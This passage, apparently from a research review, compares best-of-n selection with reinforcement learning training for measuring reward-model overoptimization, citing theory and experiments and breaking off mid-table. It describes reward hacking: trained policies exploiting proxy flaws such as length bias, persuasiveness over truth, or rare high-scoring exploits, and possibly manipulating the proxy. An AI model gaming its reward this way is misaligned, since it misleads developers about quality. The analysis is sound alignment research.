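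Erik Jenner answered with an example in which X is the proxy reward, Y is the gold reward, and the two are jointly normal with a positive correlation. Suppose both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.7. The highest X among 1,000 pairs averages 3.2, and the Y paired with it averages 0.7 times as much, or about 2.3. A parameter change could instead shift the mean of X to 3.2 and leave everything else alone. A single draw would then have the same average proxy reward but an average gold reward of 0. Jenner did not know what kind of change reinforcement learning makes in practice, and claimed only that changing parameters can destroy a correlation in a way that selection does not.

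In this example, a KL penalty would work against the harmful change. Raising X by 3.2 with the least KL divergence also raises Y by 2.3 and requires about 5.3 nats, while shifting X alone requires about 10.3 nats. The exact optimum therefore preserves the correlation, as Buck's argument implies. Jenner's concern applies to training runs that have a weak penalty, stop far from the optimum, or use a network that cannot represent it.

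Sam Marks described an example of that last kind of network, which he worked out with Eric Neyman and Drake Thomas. The network mixes three components with weights that add up to one, and training changes only these weights. Component A makes an answer both true and persuasive, B makes it only true, and C makes it only persuasive.

Suppose the weights start out equal, A and B have an average strength of 1, and C has an average strength of 1.2. All three strengths have a standard deviation of 1. The reward measures persuasiveness.

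| Policy | Average persuasiveness | Average truthfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Best-of-4 | 1.22 | 0.91 |
| After training | 1.20 | 0 |

Best-of-4 raises truthfulness because A is often what makes an answer persuasive. Training puts all the weight on C, which produces slightly more persuasiveness than A. If C's average strength were 0.9 instead, training would put all the weight on A and truthfulness would rise to 1. As Marks put it, training amplifies whatever causes a high reward, while filtering depends only on what correlates with it.

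Paul Christiano objected that the example's result comes from a limit on the model's capabilities. Because the weights must add up to one, more persuasion from C leaves less room for truth. Christiano argued that with a KL penalty, only such a limit can produce this mismatch. Without the penalty, the result depends on the details of gradient descent, though the two methods seemed to him "quite similar in practice". Marks was also skeptical that the example explains the overoptimization seen in experiments, since overoptimization also happens in best-of-n, where this mechanism does not operate.

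Jenner's more general picture was that a network has partly separate mechanisms for producing truth and for producing high ratings, and that training strengthens only the second. Another commenter guessed that training would strengthen both, the high-rating mechanism only slightly more, and that the result would not clearly differ from selection. Neither offered measurements of these mechanisms, and Jenner became less sure of the argument after considering the tilted policy.

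Several commenters also doubted that heavy filtering is safe. Jenner suggested that filtering may look safer only because nobody filters hard enough to please raters as much as a trained model does. If raters prefer simple answers and the simplest ones tend to be false, heavy filtering will favor false answers too. Rohin Shah expected extreme answers to be a worse problem for filtering than for training, because filtering can reach a high score only by sampling further into the extremes, whereas training can change the mechanism that produces the answers.

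LawrenceC compared best-of-n to a quantilizer, a method that picks at random from the top fraction of the base model's answers. If a quantilizer uses the top 1%, the expected harm from its answers is at most 100 times the base model's, however harm is measured. The n-fold cap gives best-of-n a similar guarantee, with n in place of 100. This guarantee is useful at n = 64 if the base model rarely does harm, but it rules out almost nothing at n = 10 trillion. LawrenceC thought selection that strong was "not clearly safe either".

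### Rare answers with enormous rewards

LawrenceC saw one exception to Buck's comparison, when the proxy reward hugely overrates an answer. Suppose that the base model writes a million ordinary sentences with equal probability and that their rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 100. One adversarial sentence is just as likely as each of the others but has a reward of 100,000. Choosing at random from the sentences that score above 99 returns the adversarial one about once in 10,000 times. The ordinary sentences it returns have an average reward of 99.5.

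With the tilted policy, however, no setting of the KL penalty noticeably improves the ordinary sentences without making the adversarial one dominate. At α = 0.0001, the policy returns the adversarial sentence 2% of the time, and the average reward of its ordinary sentences rises only from 50 to 50.08. At α = 0.0002, it returns the adversarial sentence 99.8% of the time. Capping the reward at 100 would solve the problem.

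*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this kind of failure can occur. It defines the proxy reward as the gold reward plus an error. A reward is heavy-tailed if its chance of exceeding a level t falls more slowly, as t grows, than any decaying exponential function of t. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, which a heavy-tailed error can cause, then some policies have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward, an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base model, and a gold reward no better than the base model's.

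The proof takes the answers whose reward exceeds a high threshold t and raises their total probability to c/t, for some constant c. Each has a reward above t, so together they add about c or more to the average reward. The KL divergence is roughly c/t times the logarithm of the factor by which their probability increased. With a heavy tail, that logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence shrinks to zero as t rises.

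For a concrete case, suppose that the error exceeds t with probability 1/t², that c is 10, and that the gold reward is small enough to ignore in the total:

| Threshold t | Probability above t, base model | Probability above t, new policy | KL divergence in nats | Rise in average proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1% | 0.08 | about 20 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 0.1% | 0.01 | about 20 |
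| 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.001% | 0.00015 | about 20 |

In the last row, 99.999% of the policy's answers are just like the base model's. The proxy reward has soared because of one answer in 100,000, but the average gold reward has hardly moved. A developer who relied on KL divergence as a warning would see nothing wrong.

Best-of-n cannot produce such a policy. The policy in the middle row makes some answers 100,000 times as likely, which would require an n of at least 100,000 and about 10.5 nats. Best-of-n also cannot change one answer in 1,000 and leave the rest alone, because it selects every answer by the same rule. To raise the average by 20 in this example, it needs about 154 draws and 4 nats. Because best-of-n can make an answer at most n times as likely, it can multiply the average of a nonnegative reward by at most n.

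Kwa and colleagues also studied keeping only answers whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold, which is roughly what best-of-n does. They assumed that the proxy's error is independent of the gold reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail. Under these assumptions, the average gold reward of the remaining answers returns to the base model's average as the threshold rises, because a very high proxy reward almost always comes from an extreme error on an ordinary answer. Best-of-n experiments can therefore show that heavy-tailed errors make optimization useless, but they suggest that this takes a large KL divergence, whereas a trained policy could fail in the same way with almost none.

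The theorem proves that such policies exist, but it is less clear whether training would find one. Kwa and colleagues note that this depends on training dynamics. They think it more likely that the proxy reward and the KL divergence would both grow, in which case the gold reward might also rise. A bounded reward rules out the failure, but it can distort the goal when real gains and losses are heavy-tailed, as with financial returns.

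Current reward models may not have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues examined two, with about 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger one's scores for 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model looked roughly like a bell curve, which has light tails. Its scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores, and the best one they found scored about 1.9 points above the chat model's average but was extremely unlikely under that model. Using it in 1% of answers would raise the average reward by about 0.02, with a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the chat model. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, so it could have missed a larger error.

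Kwa and colleagues proved that weakening the KL penalty raises the gold reward without limit when the gold reward and the error are independent, both have light tails, and the gold reward has no upper limit. A similar result holds for selection by threshold. Under these conditions, overoptimization would not occur with either method, yet Gao and colleagues observed it in 2022. Kwa and colleagues suggest that real errors depend on the quality of the answer. For example, if large errors occur only on mediocre answers, the highest scores will go to mediocre answers even though the tails are light. This dependence affects both selection and training, so for light-tailed reward models the theorems give less reason to expect the two methods to fail differently.

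### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

A reward model that is better for selection may also not be better for training. Best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores. A reward model that ranks every pair of answers correctly is therefore optimal for selection, because best-of-n will always return the answer with the highest gold reward among the n it drew.

Such a reward model can still be poor for training. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that training is slow when the reward variance is low, meaning that the model's likely answers all get nearly the same score. Policy gradient methods, which include PPO and GRPO, strengthen an answer according to how far its reward is above average. When nearly all rewards are close to average, the gradient is close to zero. Razin and colleagues also showed that the gradient cannot quickly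 recover during training. As the variance falls, the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to the variance to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times as long.

An invented example shows how the rankings can reverse. The base model gives three answers with equal probability, and two reward models score answers between −1 and 1:

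| Answer | Gold reward | Reward model A | Reward model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 0 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Fair | 0.5 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Good | 1 | 1.00 | 0.9 |

Model A ranks the good, fair and bad answers correctly but uses nearly all of its range to separate them from gibberish, which the base model never writes. Model B wrongly ranks the fair answer first. With a large n, best-of-n returns the good answer under A and the fair one under B. But at the start of training, the gold reward rises 45 times as fast under B, because B scores the bad answer well below the other two.

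With enough training and no KL penalty, B would lose its advantage. The policy would settle on the fair answer and the gold reward would fall back to its starting value of 0.5, whereas A would eventually lead to the good answer. But real runs have limited time, and many use a penalty. With a penalty that sets α to 5, the tilted policy for A returns the good answer only 1.1 times as often as the bad one, so even unlimited training would barely improve the policy. Rescaling the scores within each batch would remove much of the difference between A and B in this simple case.

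Razin and colleagues proved a much stronger reversal. They showed that for any starting policy, training with some perfectly accurate reward model raises the gold reward arbitrarily slowly, while training with some almost entirely inaccurate one raises it faster. The proof assumes exact gradients and a simplified policy with a separate adjustable parameter for each answer. Their experiments on language models with up to 8 billion parameters supported the link between variance and speed. In some experiments, training on a proxy with higher variance gave better results than training directly on the gold reward.

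They also proved that the best reward model depends on the policy, because a reward model may separate one language model's likely answers well and another's poorly. Best-of-n tests on one base model can therefore mislead someone who plans to train a different one. The reward variance can also change during a single run as the policy's likely answers change.

### Coverage and the growth of error

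The n-fold cap also limits how much a reward model's errors can affect best-of-n. Let ε² be the average squared error on the base model's answers. Selection can raise this average at most n-fold, so the average error on the selected answers is at most √(nε²). If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and ε is 0.01, this limit is 0.08 for n = 64 and 0.32 for n = 1,000. At n = 10,000 the limit is uninformative because it reaches 1, the full range of the reward.

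Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, combined this error with the benefit of drawing more answers. They compared best-of-n with an ideal policy and proved that its shortfall in gold reward is, up to constants and with rewards at most 1, no more than

C × log(1/ε²) / n + √(nε²)

C measures how well the base model covers the ideal policy's answers. It is the average, over those answers, of each answer's probability under the ideal policy divided by its probability under the base model. If the ideal policy always gives one particular answer and the base model gives it once in 1,000 tries, C is 1,000. The bound applies only when n is somewhat larger than C. In this example, an experiment with n = 64 would rarely draw the ideal answer, so its results would be little evidence about a trained policy that gives that answer routinely.

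The first term falls as n grows and the second rises, so the guarantee is best at some value of n and gets worse beyond it. Huang and colleagues also constructed cases in which the gold reward gets worse as the second term predicts.

Training with a KL penalty has no comparable protection, since the tilted policy's density ratio can grow exponentially with the reward. A reward model with a tiny average error on the base model's answers could therefore be badly wrong on most of a trained policy's answers. Huang and colleagues analyze a penalty on the chi-squared divergence, which averages the squared difference between the density ratio and one, and so penalizes large ratios much more heavily than KL divergence does. This penalty caps the optimal policy's density ratio at roughly the reward's maximum divided by the strength of the penalty, so training that reached this optimum would share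 best-of-n's most important safeguard.

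## Experiments that measured gold reward under both methods

The theory shows that best-of-n and training can give different results, but not how much the results differ with real reward models. Measuring the difference requires optimizing the same proxy reward with both methods and scoring the outputs with the same gold reward. Gao and colleagues did this in 2022, and later researchers have reused their set-up.

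### The 2022 experiment

The gold reward model, which stood in for human judges, had 6 billion parameters. It came from InstructGPT, OpenAI's project to train language models to follow instructions. The experiment went as follows:

1. A GPT-3 model, already fine-tuned on human-written demonstrations, wrote pairs of answers to a broad range of instructions.
2. The gold reward model scored 100,000 pairs, and the answer with the higher score always counted as the preferred one.
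3. The researchers trained proxy reward models on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.
4. They optimized each proxy with best-of-n and with PPO, and measured the gold reward along the way.

The main policy had 1.2 billion parameters. Most of the PPO runs had no KL penalty, so the reward did not penalize the policy for moving away from the base model. The researchers shifted the scores so that the base model's average was zero, and rescaled the gold reward to have a standard deviation of 1.

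Because the gold model generated the labels, the proxies' errors came only from having too few parameters or too little data. Labels from real people can also fail to reflect what those people want, and Gao and colleagues note that their experiment leaves this problem out.

### Two curves for gold reward

The gold reward rose and then fell under both methods, but along curves of different shapes. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the base model, the curves that fitted best were:

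Best-of-n: gold reward = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Roughly, α sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly the proxy's flaws later reduce it.

Neither formula comes from a theory, so the evidence for each is how well it predicts. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and only then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The new results followed the predicted curve. The reinforcement learning formula has weaker support. The researchers fitted it to the early part of their runs and compared it with the later part, but they did not make this prediction in advance. The formula also cannot be right near the start of training, where it implies an infinitely steep rise. Replacing log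 d with log(1 + d) fixes this, but the modified formula extrapolated substantially worse.

Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/2β and its height is α²/4β. (A caption in the paper labels α/2β the maximum gold score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is where log d = α/β − 1, and its height is β times that d.

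Suppose, purely for illustration, that α = 0.6 and β = 0.12 for best-of-n, and α = 0.36 and β = 0.12 for reinforcement learning. These values are invented, but they reproduce the pattern in the experiment:

| KL divergence in nats | d | Gold reward, best-of-n | Gold reward, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| 6.25 | 2.5 | 0.75 (peak) | 0.63 |
| 10 | 3.16 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
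| 25 | 5 | 0 | 0.83 |
| 54.6 | 7.39 | −2.12 | 0.89 (peak) |

A developer who ran only the best-of-n experiment would see gold reward peak at 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 samples per prompt. Stopping a reinforcement learning run at that KL divergence would give a gold reward of 0.63, while continuing to 54.6 nats would give 0.89. The lower rows of the best-of-n column are impractical to test, since reaching 25 nats would take about 200 billion samples per prompt.

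The formulas also imply that reinforcement learning can go proportionally further past its peak than best-of-n before losing all of its gains. Whatever the coefficients are, best-of-n loses them when the KL divergence reaches 4 times its value at the peak, and reinforcement learning loses them at about 7.4 times.

Larger proxies had a smaller β under both methods, so the gold reward declined less with optimization. In reinforcement learning, α barely changed with proxy size, and Gao and colleagues could fit all the runs with a single value. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed with proxy size. More training data also helped under both methods, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. The same changes therefore made reward models more robust under both methods, even though a coefficient measured with one method could not be used for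 the other.

### How the comparison depends on the horizontal axis

Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against KL divergence and found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the answers and to overoptimize.

This is partly because the KL divergence of best-of-n grows only with the logarithm of n. In PPO without a penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so its square root, d, grew roughly in proportion to the steps. Doubling the length of a run therefore roughly doubles d, whereas raising n from 1,000 to 60,000 increases d only from 2.4 to 3.2.

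Plotting gold reward against proxy reward made best-of-n and reinforcement learning look much more alike. Early on, however, reinforcement learning had to raise the proxy reward further than best-of-n did to achieve the same gold reward. Later, it reached a higher peak gold reward than best-of-n.

Proxy reward is more useful than KL divergence for using best-of-n as a guide to training. A developer could track the proxy reward throughout training and look up the gold reward that best-of-n achieved at the same score. In this experiment, that estimate would have been too high early in training and too low around the peak, but much closer than one based on KL divergence.

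However, the method only works if best-of-n can reach the proxy rewards that training reaches. The number of samples this would take is hard to calculate in advance. Gao and colleagues found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward under either best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and the fits they tried underestimated it when extrapolated to larger KL divergences.

### Why KL divergence is a poor common scale

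Gao and colleagues concluded that KL divergence should not be used to compare the amount of optimization across methods. KL divergence measures every change in the policy, including changes that don't affect the reward. It did work well within each method. For example, policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold reward at almost the same KL divergence, though the larger one had less to gain from optimization.

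Suppose the base model chooses between two equally good words at 20 places in an answer, each with probability one half. If training happens to make it always choose the same word at each place, the KL divergence rises by 20 × log 2, or 13.9 nats, which is more than the KL divergence of best-of-60,000. Neither the proxy reward nor the gold reward changes. A small, well-aimed change can also alter a policy's behavior substantially while adding little KL divergence. In the heavy-tailed example, making a one-in-a-million group of answers appear 1% of the time added 0.08 nats.

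Best-of-n makes few wasteful changes to the policy because it reweights answers only by their proxy reward. PPO learns from a limited number of noisy samples and changes parameters that affect many answers at once, so some of its changes to the policy are likely to be unrelated to the reward.

PPO earned considerably less proxy reward than best-of-n at the same KL divergence. The tilted policy earns the highest possible proxy reward for its divergence, so it must do at least as well as best-of-n, and PPO was therefore far from the tilted policy. The proofs that link the two methods include a lemma that nearly optimal rewards imply nearly identical policies, but it gives little reassurance about runs like these.

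Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty, which discourages unnecessary changes to the policy, raised the proxy reward achieved at a given KL divergence. It did not measurably improve the gold reward at that divergence, so the gap between proxy and gold widened. The penalty made the run settle at a smaller KL divergence, much as stopping early would have done. Gao and colleagues warned that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. PPO also has a built-in limit on how far the policy moves from its own recent versions, and the researchers did not know why this seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty.

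### Why the gold reward falls

As the theorem from Kwa and colleagues on light-tailed errors implies, independent random noise in the proxy is not enough to explain the fall. If the gold reward and the noise both follow normal distributions, each extra point of proxy reward brings, on average, this much gold reward:

variance of gold / (variance of gold + variance of noise)

If the variances are equal, the gold reward rises by half a point for every point of proxy reward.

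Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers drifting away from the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may learn that length is good in itself. Optimization then produces longer and longer answers, including many that are longer than any in the training data but no better. In other experiments with a similar set-up, the researchers had seen policies write very long answers where short ones would have been preferable.

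The best-of-n samples include a riddle for which a bad answer received a high proxy reward: "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, the selected answer was "A sponge", with a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. With n = 100, it was a description of a tornado full of sharp debris, with a proxy reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34. With n = 30,000, it was an answer about potholes, and the gold reward rose to 0.55. Results for a single question are erratic like this, and the smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many questions.

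Both methods can shift outputs away from the base model's distribution, but reinforcement learning can shift them towards outputs the base model would almost never produce. Similar curves of average gold reward therefore do not show that the two methods fail in similar ways.

Gao and colleagues also warned against extrapolating their curves to much more capable models. Their models were not powerful enough to actively manipulate the proxy. A sufficiently capable policy might do so, which could break the trends they measured. The warning applies equally to the best-of-n and reinforcement learning curves, since both came from the same GPT-3 models.

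### Human judges and open models

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI paper, found the same pattern with human judges. The researchers optimized against reward models for summaries of Reddit posts, using best-of-n with different values of n and PPO with different KL penalties. When the two methods reached the same average proxy reward, the judges rated their summaries as similar in quality, but PPO had moved further from the base model. The PPO policies listed in the paper were between 1.8 and 19 nats from the base model, and the best-of-n policies between 1.2 and 5.2. The paper mentions the human ratings for this comparison but doesn't show them, so it is hard to say how closely they matched.

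In the web-browsing experiment by Nakano and colleagues, by contrast, judges favored best-of-64 over reinforcement learning. The reward models' training data may help explain why. The web-browsing reward model was trained mostly on base-model and best-of-n answers, whereas the final reward models in the summarization project were also trained on more than 8,000 comparisons between pairs of PPO-written summaries. Nakano and colleagues also trained a second reward model on separate data. It predicted human preferences well for best-of-n answers, but they recommended it as a stand-in for humans only when reinforcement learning was not involved. A gold reward model could thus be a good substitute for people when scoring best-of-n answers and a worse one when scoring answers from reinforcement learning.

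In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the models trained with reinforcement learning seemed to do about as well as best-of-64 or better. The best-of-64 results came from an earlier stage of the project with different data and settings, and the paper describes the comparison as very rough.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* repeated the 2022 experiment with openly available models. It used a policy with 1.4 billion parameters and a gold reward model with 7 billion, and reproduced the main trends under both methods. However, overoptimization was difficult to see with best-of-n until the researchers deliberately mislabelled 25% of the training comparisons. Compute limited them to n = 12,500, or about 8.4 nats, which took around 700 GPU-hours for 1,000 prompts. A best-of-n experiment may therefore show no decline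 in the gold reward simply because it stopped at too small an n.

Their PPO plots extend to 150 nats, but the PPO and best-of-n scales are not comparable, partly because they calculated KL divergence differently for each method. For best-of-n they used the standard formula. For PPO they averaged half the squared logarithm of the density ratio, which is close to the KL divergence when a policy has changed only a little but can be far too high when it has changed a lot. For example, if the logarithm were 17 for every answer, the true KL divergence would be 17 nats, but this estimate would be about 145.

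The two methods' answers went wrong in different ways. When asked for the closest airport to Seattle, best-of-12,500 with a single reward model gave one sentence that named the right airport but then added an irrelevant detail about a direct flight from San Francisco. The PPO policy wrote a long paragraph repeating that the airport was a major hub and a popular destination. The reward model seems to have favored length regardless of content, and PPO exploited this much more than best-of-n did. A reader of only the best-of-n answers would have expected mistakes and invented details, but probably not this much repetition.

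Gold reward still falls during training with newer models and methods. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained story-writing policies with online direct preference optimization, which repeatedly samples two answers from the current policy and trains it to favor the one that a judge model prefers. In one run, the judge and the policy each had 4 billion parameters. A gold judge with 32 billion parameters rated the policy through head-to-head comparisons, and the rating peaked at 803 and had dropped to 501 by step 460. They did not run best-of-n with the same judges, so their results cannot show whether best-of-n would have predicted the drop.

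### A law that fits best-of-n and tilting

In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how the best achievable gold reward depends on the amount of preference data, a relationship that Gao and colleagues had not been able to describe cleanly. The 2026 results seem at first to show that one law covers both methods.

They began with a simplified model in which each possible answer has an independent, normally distributed gold reward with standard deviation σ. The developer has M comparisons between pairs of answers and a KL budget of K nats, and only a share p of all answers is relevant to any given prompt. They proved that no policy can improve the average gold reward by more than

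σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The KL budget limits how strongly the policy can favor particular answers. The data limit how many answers the developer has information about. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. If p is 1%, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises the limit set by the data from 2.3σ to 4.2σ. The paper recommends letting the KL budget grow with log(pM), because a larger budget risks overoptimization and a smaller one wastes data.

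In the simplified model, this limit applies to every policy, however the developer produces it. But the model assumes that a comparison gives no information about answers outside the pair, while real reward models are useful because they generalize to new answers. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether the law holds in practice.

Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They sampled 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, which gave them up to 300,000 comparisons for training the proxies. For testing, they drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 other prompts. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold reward across the optimization strengths they tried.

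The peak rose in line with √(log M), as predicted. For the smallest proxy, the fit explained 99.2% of the variation under best-of-n and 99.1% under the method the paper calls tilting. A formula using log M instead fitted that proxy almost as well, but fitted the two larger ones significantly worse.

Aouad and colleagues compared best-of-n with tilting without training a policy, so the close agreement between the two methods is not evidence about training. They approximated the tilted policy by taking the same 8,192 test answers and weighting each in proportion to the exponential of a constant times its proxy reward. Best-of-n, as they measured it, also weights these answers, but by rank. At the weakest optimization, both methods weight all the answers equally. As optimization increases, both favor high-scoring answers more strongly, until they pick only the answer with the highest proxy reward.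 Because the methods change in such similar ways, it is not surprising that their peaks are similar.

The fixed pool also excludes the cases in which training might behave differently. Reweighting cannot add an answer that is missing from the pool, and the KL divergence from an equal weighting cannot exceed log 8,192, or about 9 nats. An exploit with a probability of one in a million would appear in the pool for only about one of the 128 prompts.

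Aouad and colleagues describe tilting as an idealized form of reinforcement learning and leave tests with trained policies to future work. Until someone runs those tests, their recommended KL budget is a guide only to selection. PPO may need several times as much KL as selection to reach its peak gold reward, as it did in the 2022 experiment.

### Random errors and systematic ones

Best-of-n can also be the more pessimistic test, although the experiments so far might suggest that it is always the more optimistic one. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, Hou (2026) damaged an automatic checker for grade-school mathematics in controlled ways. Hou then used the damaged checker both as the selector for best-of-32 and as the reward for training a 1-billion-parameter model with GRPO. The undamaged checker supplied the gold reward.

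| Checker | Accuracy with best-of-32 | Gain kept | Accuracy after training | Gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 77.2% | 100% | 44.4% | 100% |
| 10% of verdicts reversed at random | 53.1% | 57% | 42.1% and 45.9% | 91% and 106% |
| Checks only the answer's format | 21.3% | about 1% | 26.0% and 22.5% | 30% and 16% |

The paired figures are from two training runs. Without any optimization, accuracy was 20.9% on the questions used for best-of-32 and 18.3% on those used for training. The "gain kept" columns compare each result with the result for the same method with the undamaged checker.

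Random errors hurt selection because a single wrong verdict can decide the result. Suppose only 2 of 32 answers to a hard question are correct. With 10% of verdicts reversed, the checker passes 1.8 correct answers and 3 incorrect ones on average, so an answer that passes is more likely to be wrong. Training averages over many verdicts, so a correct answer still earns 0.9 on average and an incorrect one 0.1, which pushes the policy toward correct answers. Hou argues that the smaller gap between these averages hardly matters, because GRPO and its optimizer rescale the updates.

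Best-of-n also lost more of its gain than training did when Hou reversed 30% of the checker's verdicts. Best-of-32 kept 14% of its gain, while two training runs kept 61% and 83% of theirs, measured on a separate set of questions. A developer who had tested this checker only with best-of-n could have rejected it even though it was good enough for training.

The percentages for the two methods use different reference points. Best-of-32 with the undamaged checker selected a correct answer whenever the sample contained one, so no selector could exceed its 100%. For training, 100% is the level that a single run with the undamaged checker reached after 80 steps, and a longer run might have reached a higher one.

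The format-only checker failed in a different way. About 94% of the base model's answers already had the right format, so the checker gave almost no basis for selecting among them. Training raised that share to 97% but recovered less than a third of the possible gain in accuracy. Neither method reduced accuracy below the base model's.

Hou's random reversals had no pattern for a policy to learn. A trained reward model's errors often follow a pattern, such as a preference for long answers. Training can then make the same averaging harmful by reinforcing the error on every prompt where it appears.

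## Whether a reward model that works for best-of-n also works for training

Hou's three checkers ranked in roughly the same order under best-of-n and under training, although they kept very different shares of their gains. A developer who only has to choose a reward model needs only that order. Larger comparisons suggest that best-of-n usually identifies very bad reward models, but poorly predicts which of several good ones will produce the best trained policy.

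### Seventeen reward models under both methods

*RewardBench 2* contains 1,865 prompts, and on most of them a reward model has to score the one correct answer above three incorrect ones. The researchers also ran two experiments to test whether a good benchmark score predicts good results in use.

In the first, 113 reward models each chose among 16 answers from the same 8-billion-parameter model, Tulu 3 8B SFT. The seven sets of tasks included mathematics, programming and factual questions. The average score of the chosen answers correlated at 0.87 with the benchmark score, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. The researchers also tried stronger models to generate the answers, but these got more of their 16 answers right, so the reward model's choice mattered less. A best-of-n test can therefore make reward models look equally good because the base model rarely fails.

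In the second experiment, the researchers used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with PPO. For each reward model, they tried several settings and reported the average score of the best checkpoint (a saved version of the policy) across nine sets of tasks. The starting model scored 54.1. For comparison, a version trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from fixed pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model, scored 60.3.

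| Reward models | Number | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 score | PPO score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the Tulu family, with training prompts like those in PPO | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| The same, but deliberately weakened with reversed preference labels | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| From the Tulu family, with different training prompts | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
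| From Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The best-of-16 and PPO columns cover different tasks, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful. The nine reward models in the first row differ by almost 19 points on the benchmark and almost 6 points in best-of-16, yet the policies trained with them all score within 1.2 points of one another. Within this group, best-of-16 and PPO scores have a correlation of about −0.1, so a reward model's best-of-16 score is almost no help in predicting its PPO score.

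Across all 17 reward models the correlation is about 0.85, mainly because of the three weakened ones. Without them it is about −0.54. A developer who chose among the other 14 by best-of-16 score would have picked a Llama-based reward model that scored 56.4. PPO with that reward model reached 54.5, barely above the starting model. The reward model with the lowest best-of-16 score of the 14 produced a policy that scored 60.2, the fourth-highest result.

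Other benchmarks had the same problem. On the original RewardBench, for example, the three Llama-based reward models scored between 88.6 and 89.3, and the nine in the first row scored between 76.2 and 85.9.

### What the best-of-16 test leaves out

The Llama-based reward models were the best of the 17 at choosing among the starting model's own answers, so their poor results in PPO cannot be because they failed to recognise good answers from that model. The two families are also closely related, since Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct were trained from the same pretrained model and differ only in their later training.

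Overoptimization late in training is also an unlikely explanation. Each PPO score comes from the best checkpoint, so the score of a policy that improved and then collapsed would still reflect its peak. The policies trained with Llama-based reward models apparently didn't improve much at any checkpoint.

*RewardBench 2* does not establish the cause, but there are several candidates:

- **Little variation in the scores.** Razin and colleagues proved that low reward variance slows training, and it does no harm to best-of-n.
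- **The scale of the scores.** Doubling every score leaves best-of-n unchanged but makes a fixed KL penalty half as strong relative to the reward. The researchers reduced the penalty coefficient from 0.05 to 0.0325 and the gap remained, but this is a narrow range.
- **A preference for familiar answers.** In a separate test on 977 prompts, reward models leaned slightly toward answers from the model they started from, or from its close relatives. A Llama-based reward model might therefore push a Tulu policy toward features of Llama's style that do not make its answers any better.

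A developer can infer from a good best-of-n result that the reward model ranks the base model's own answers well, including the high-scoring ones among n samples. The result is not evidence that the reward model will accurately score answers that the base model rarely gives, which a trained policy may learn to give routinely. *RewardBench 2* recommends copying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model in the developer's own training set-up, instead of using the finished reward model.

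A poor best-of-n result is a more useful warning, but it can be wrong. The two worst selectors in the experiment scored 39.7 and 20.8, and the policies trained with them scored 54.2 and 38.0. But the third weakened reward model scored 49.8 in best-of-16, higher than two reward models that trained better policies. Hou's randomly damaged checker also did badly in selection but well in training.

Neither experiment measured resistance to overoptimization. Two reward models could produce equally good best checkpoints even if, with further training, one policy stayed at that level and the other soon got much worse. A developer who plans to stop training at the best checkpoint may not mind this difference, but finding that checkpoint requires a reliable measure of the gold reward.

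### Reward models for mathematics

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) found a closer link between the two methods in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*. They tested 14 openly available reward models on mathematics problems, where the gold reward is whether the final answer is correct. They used two policies, one based on Mistral 7B and the other Llama 3 8B Instruct. They ran best-of-64 with all 14 reward models, but had only enough computing power to run PPO with ten for the Mistral policy and nine for the Llama policy.

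These are some of the results for the Mistral policy on a set of 500 problems:

| Reward model | Accuracy with best-of-64 | Accuracy after PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM | 56.2% | 29.4% |
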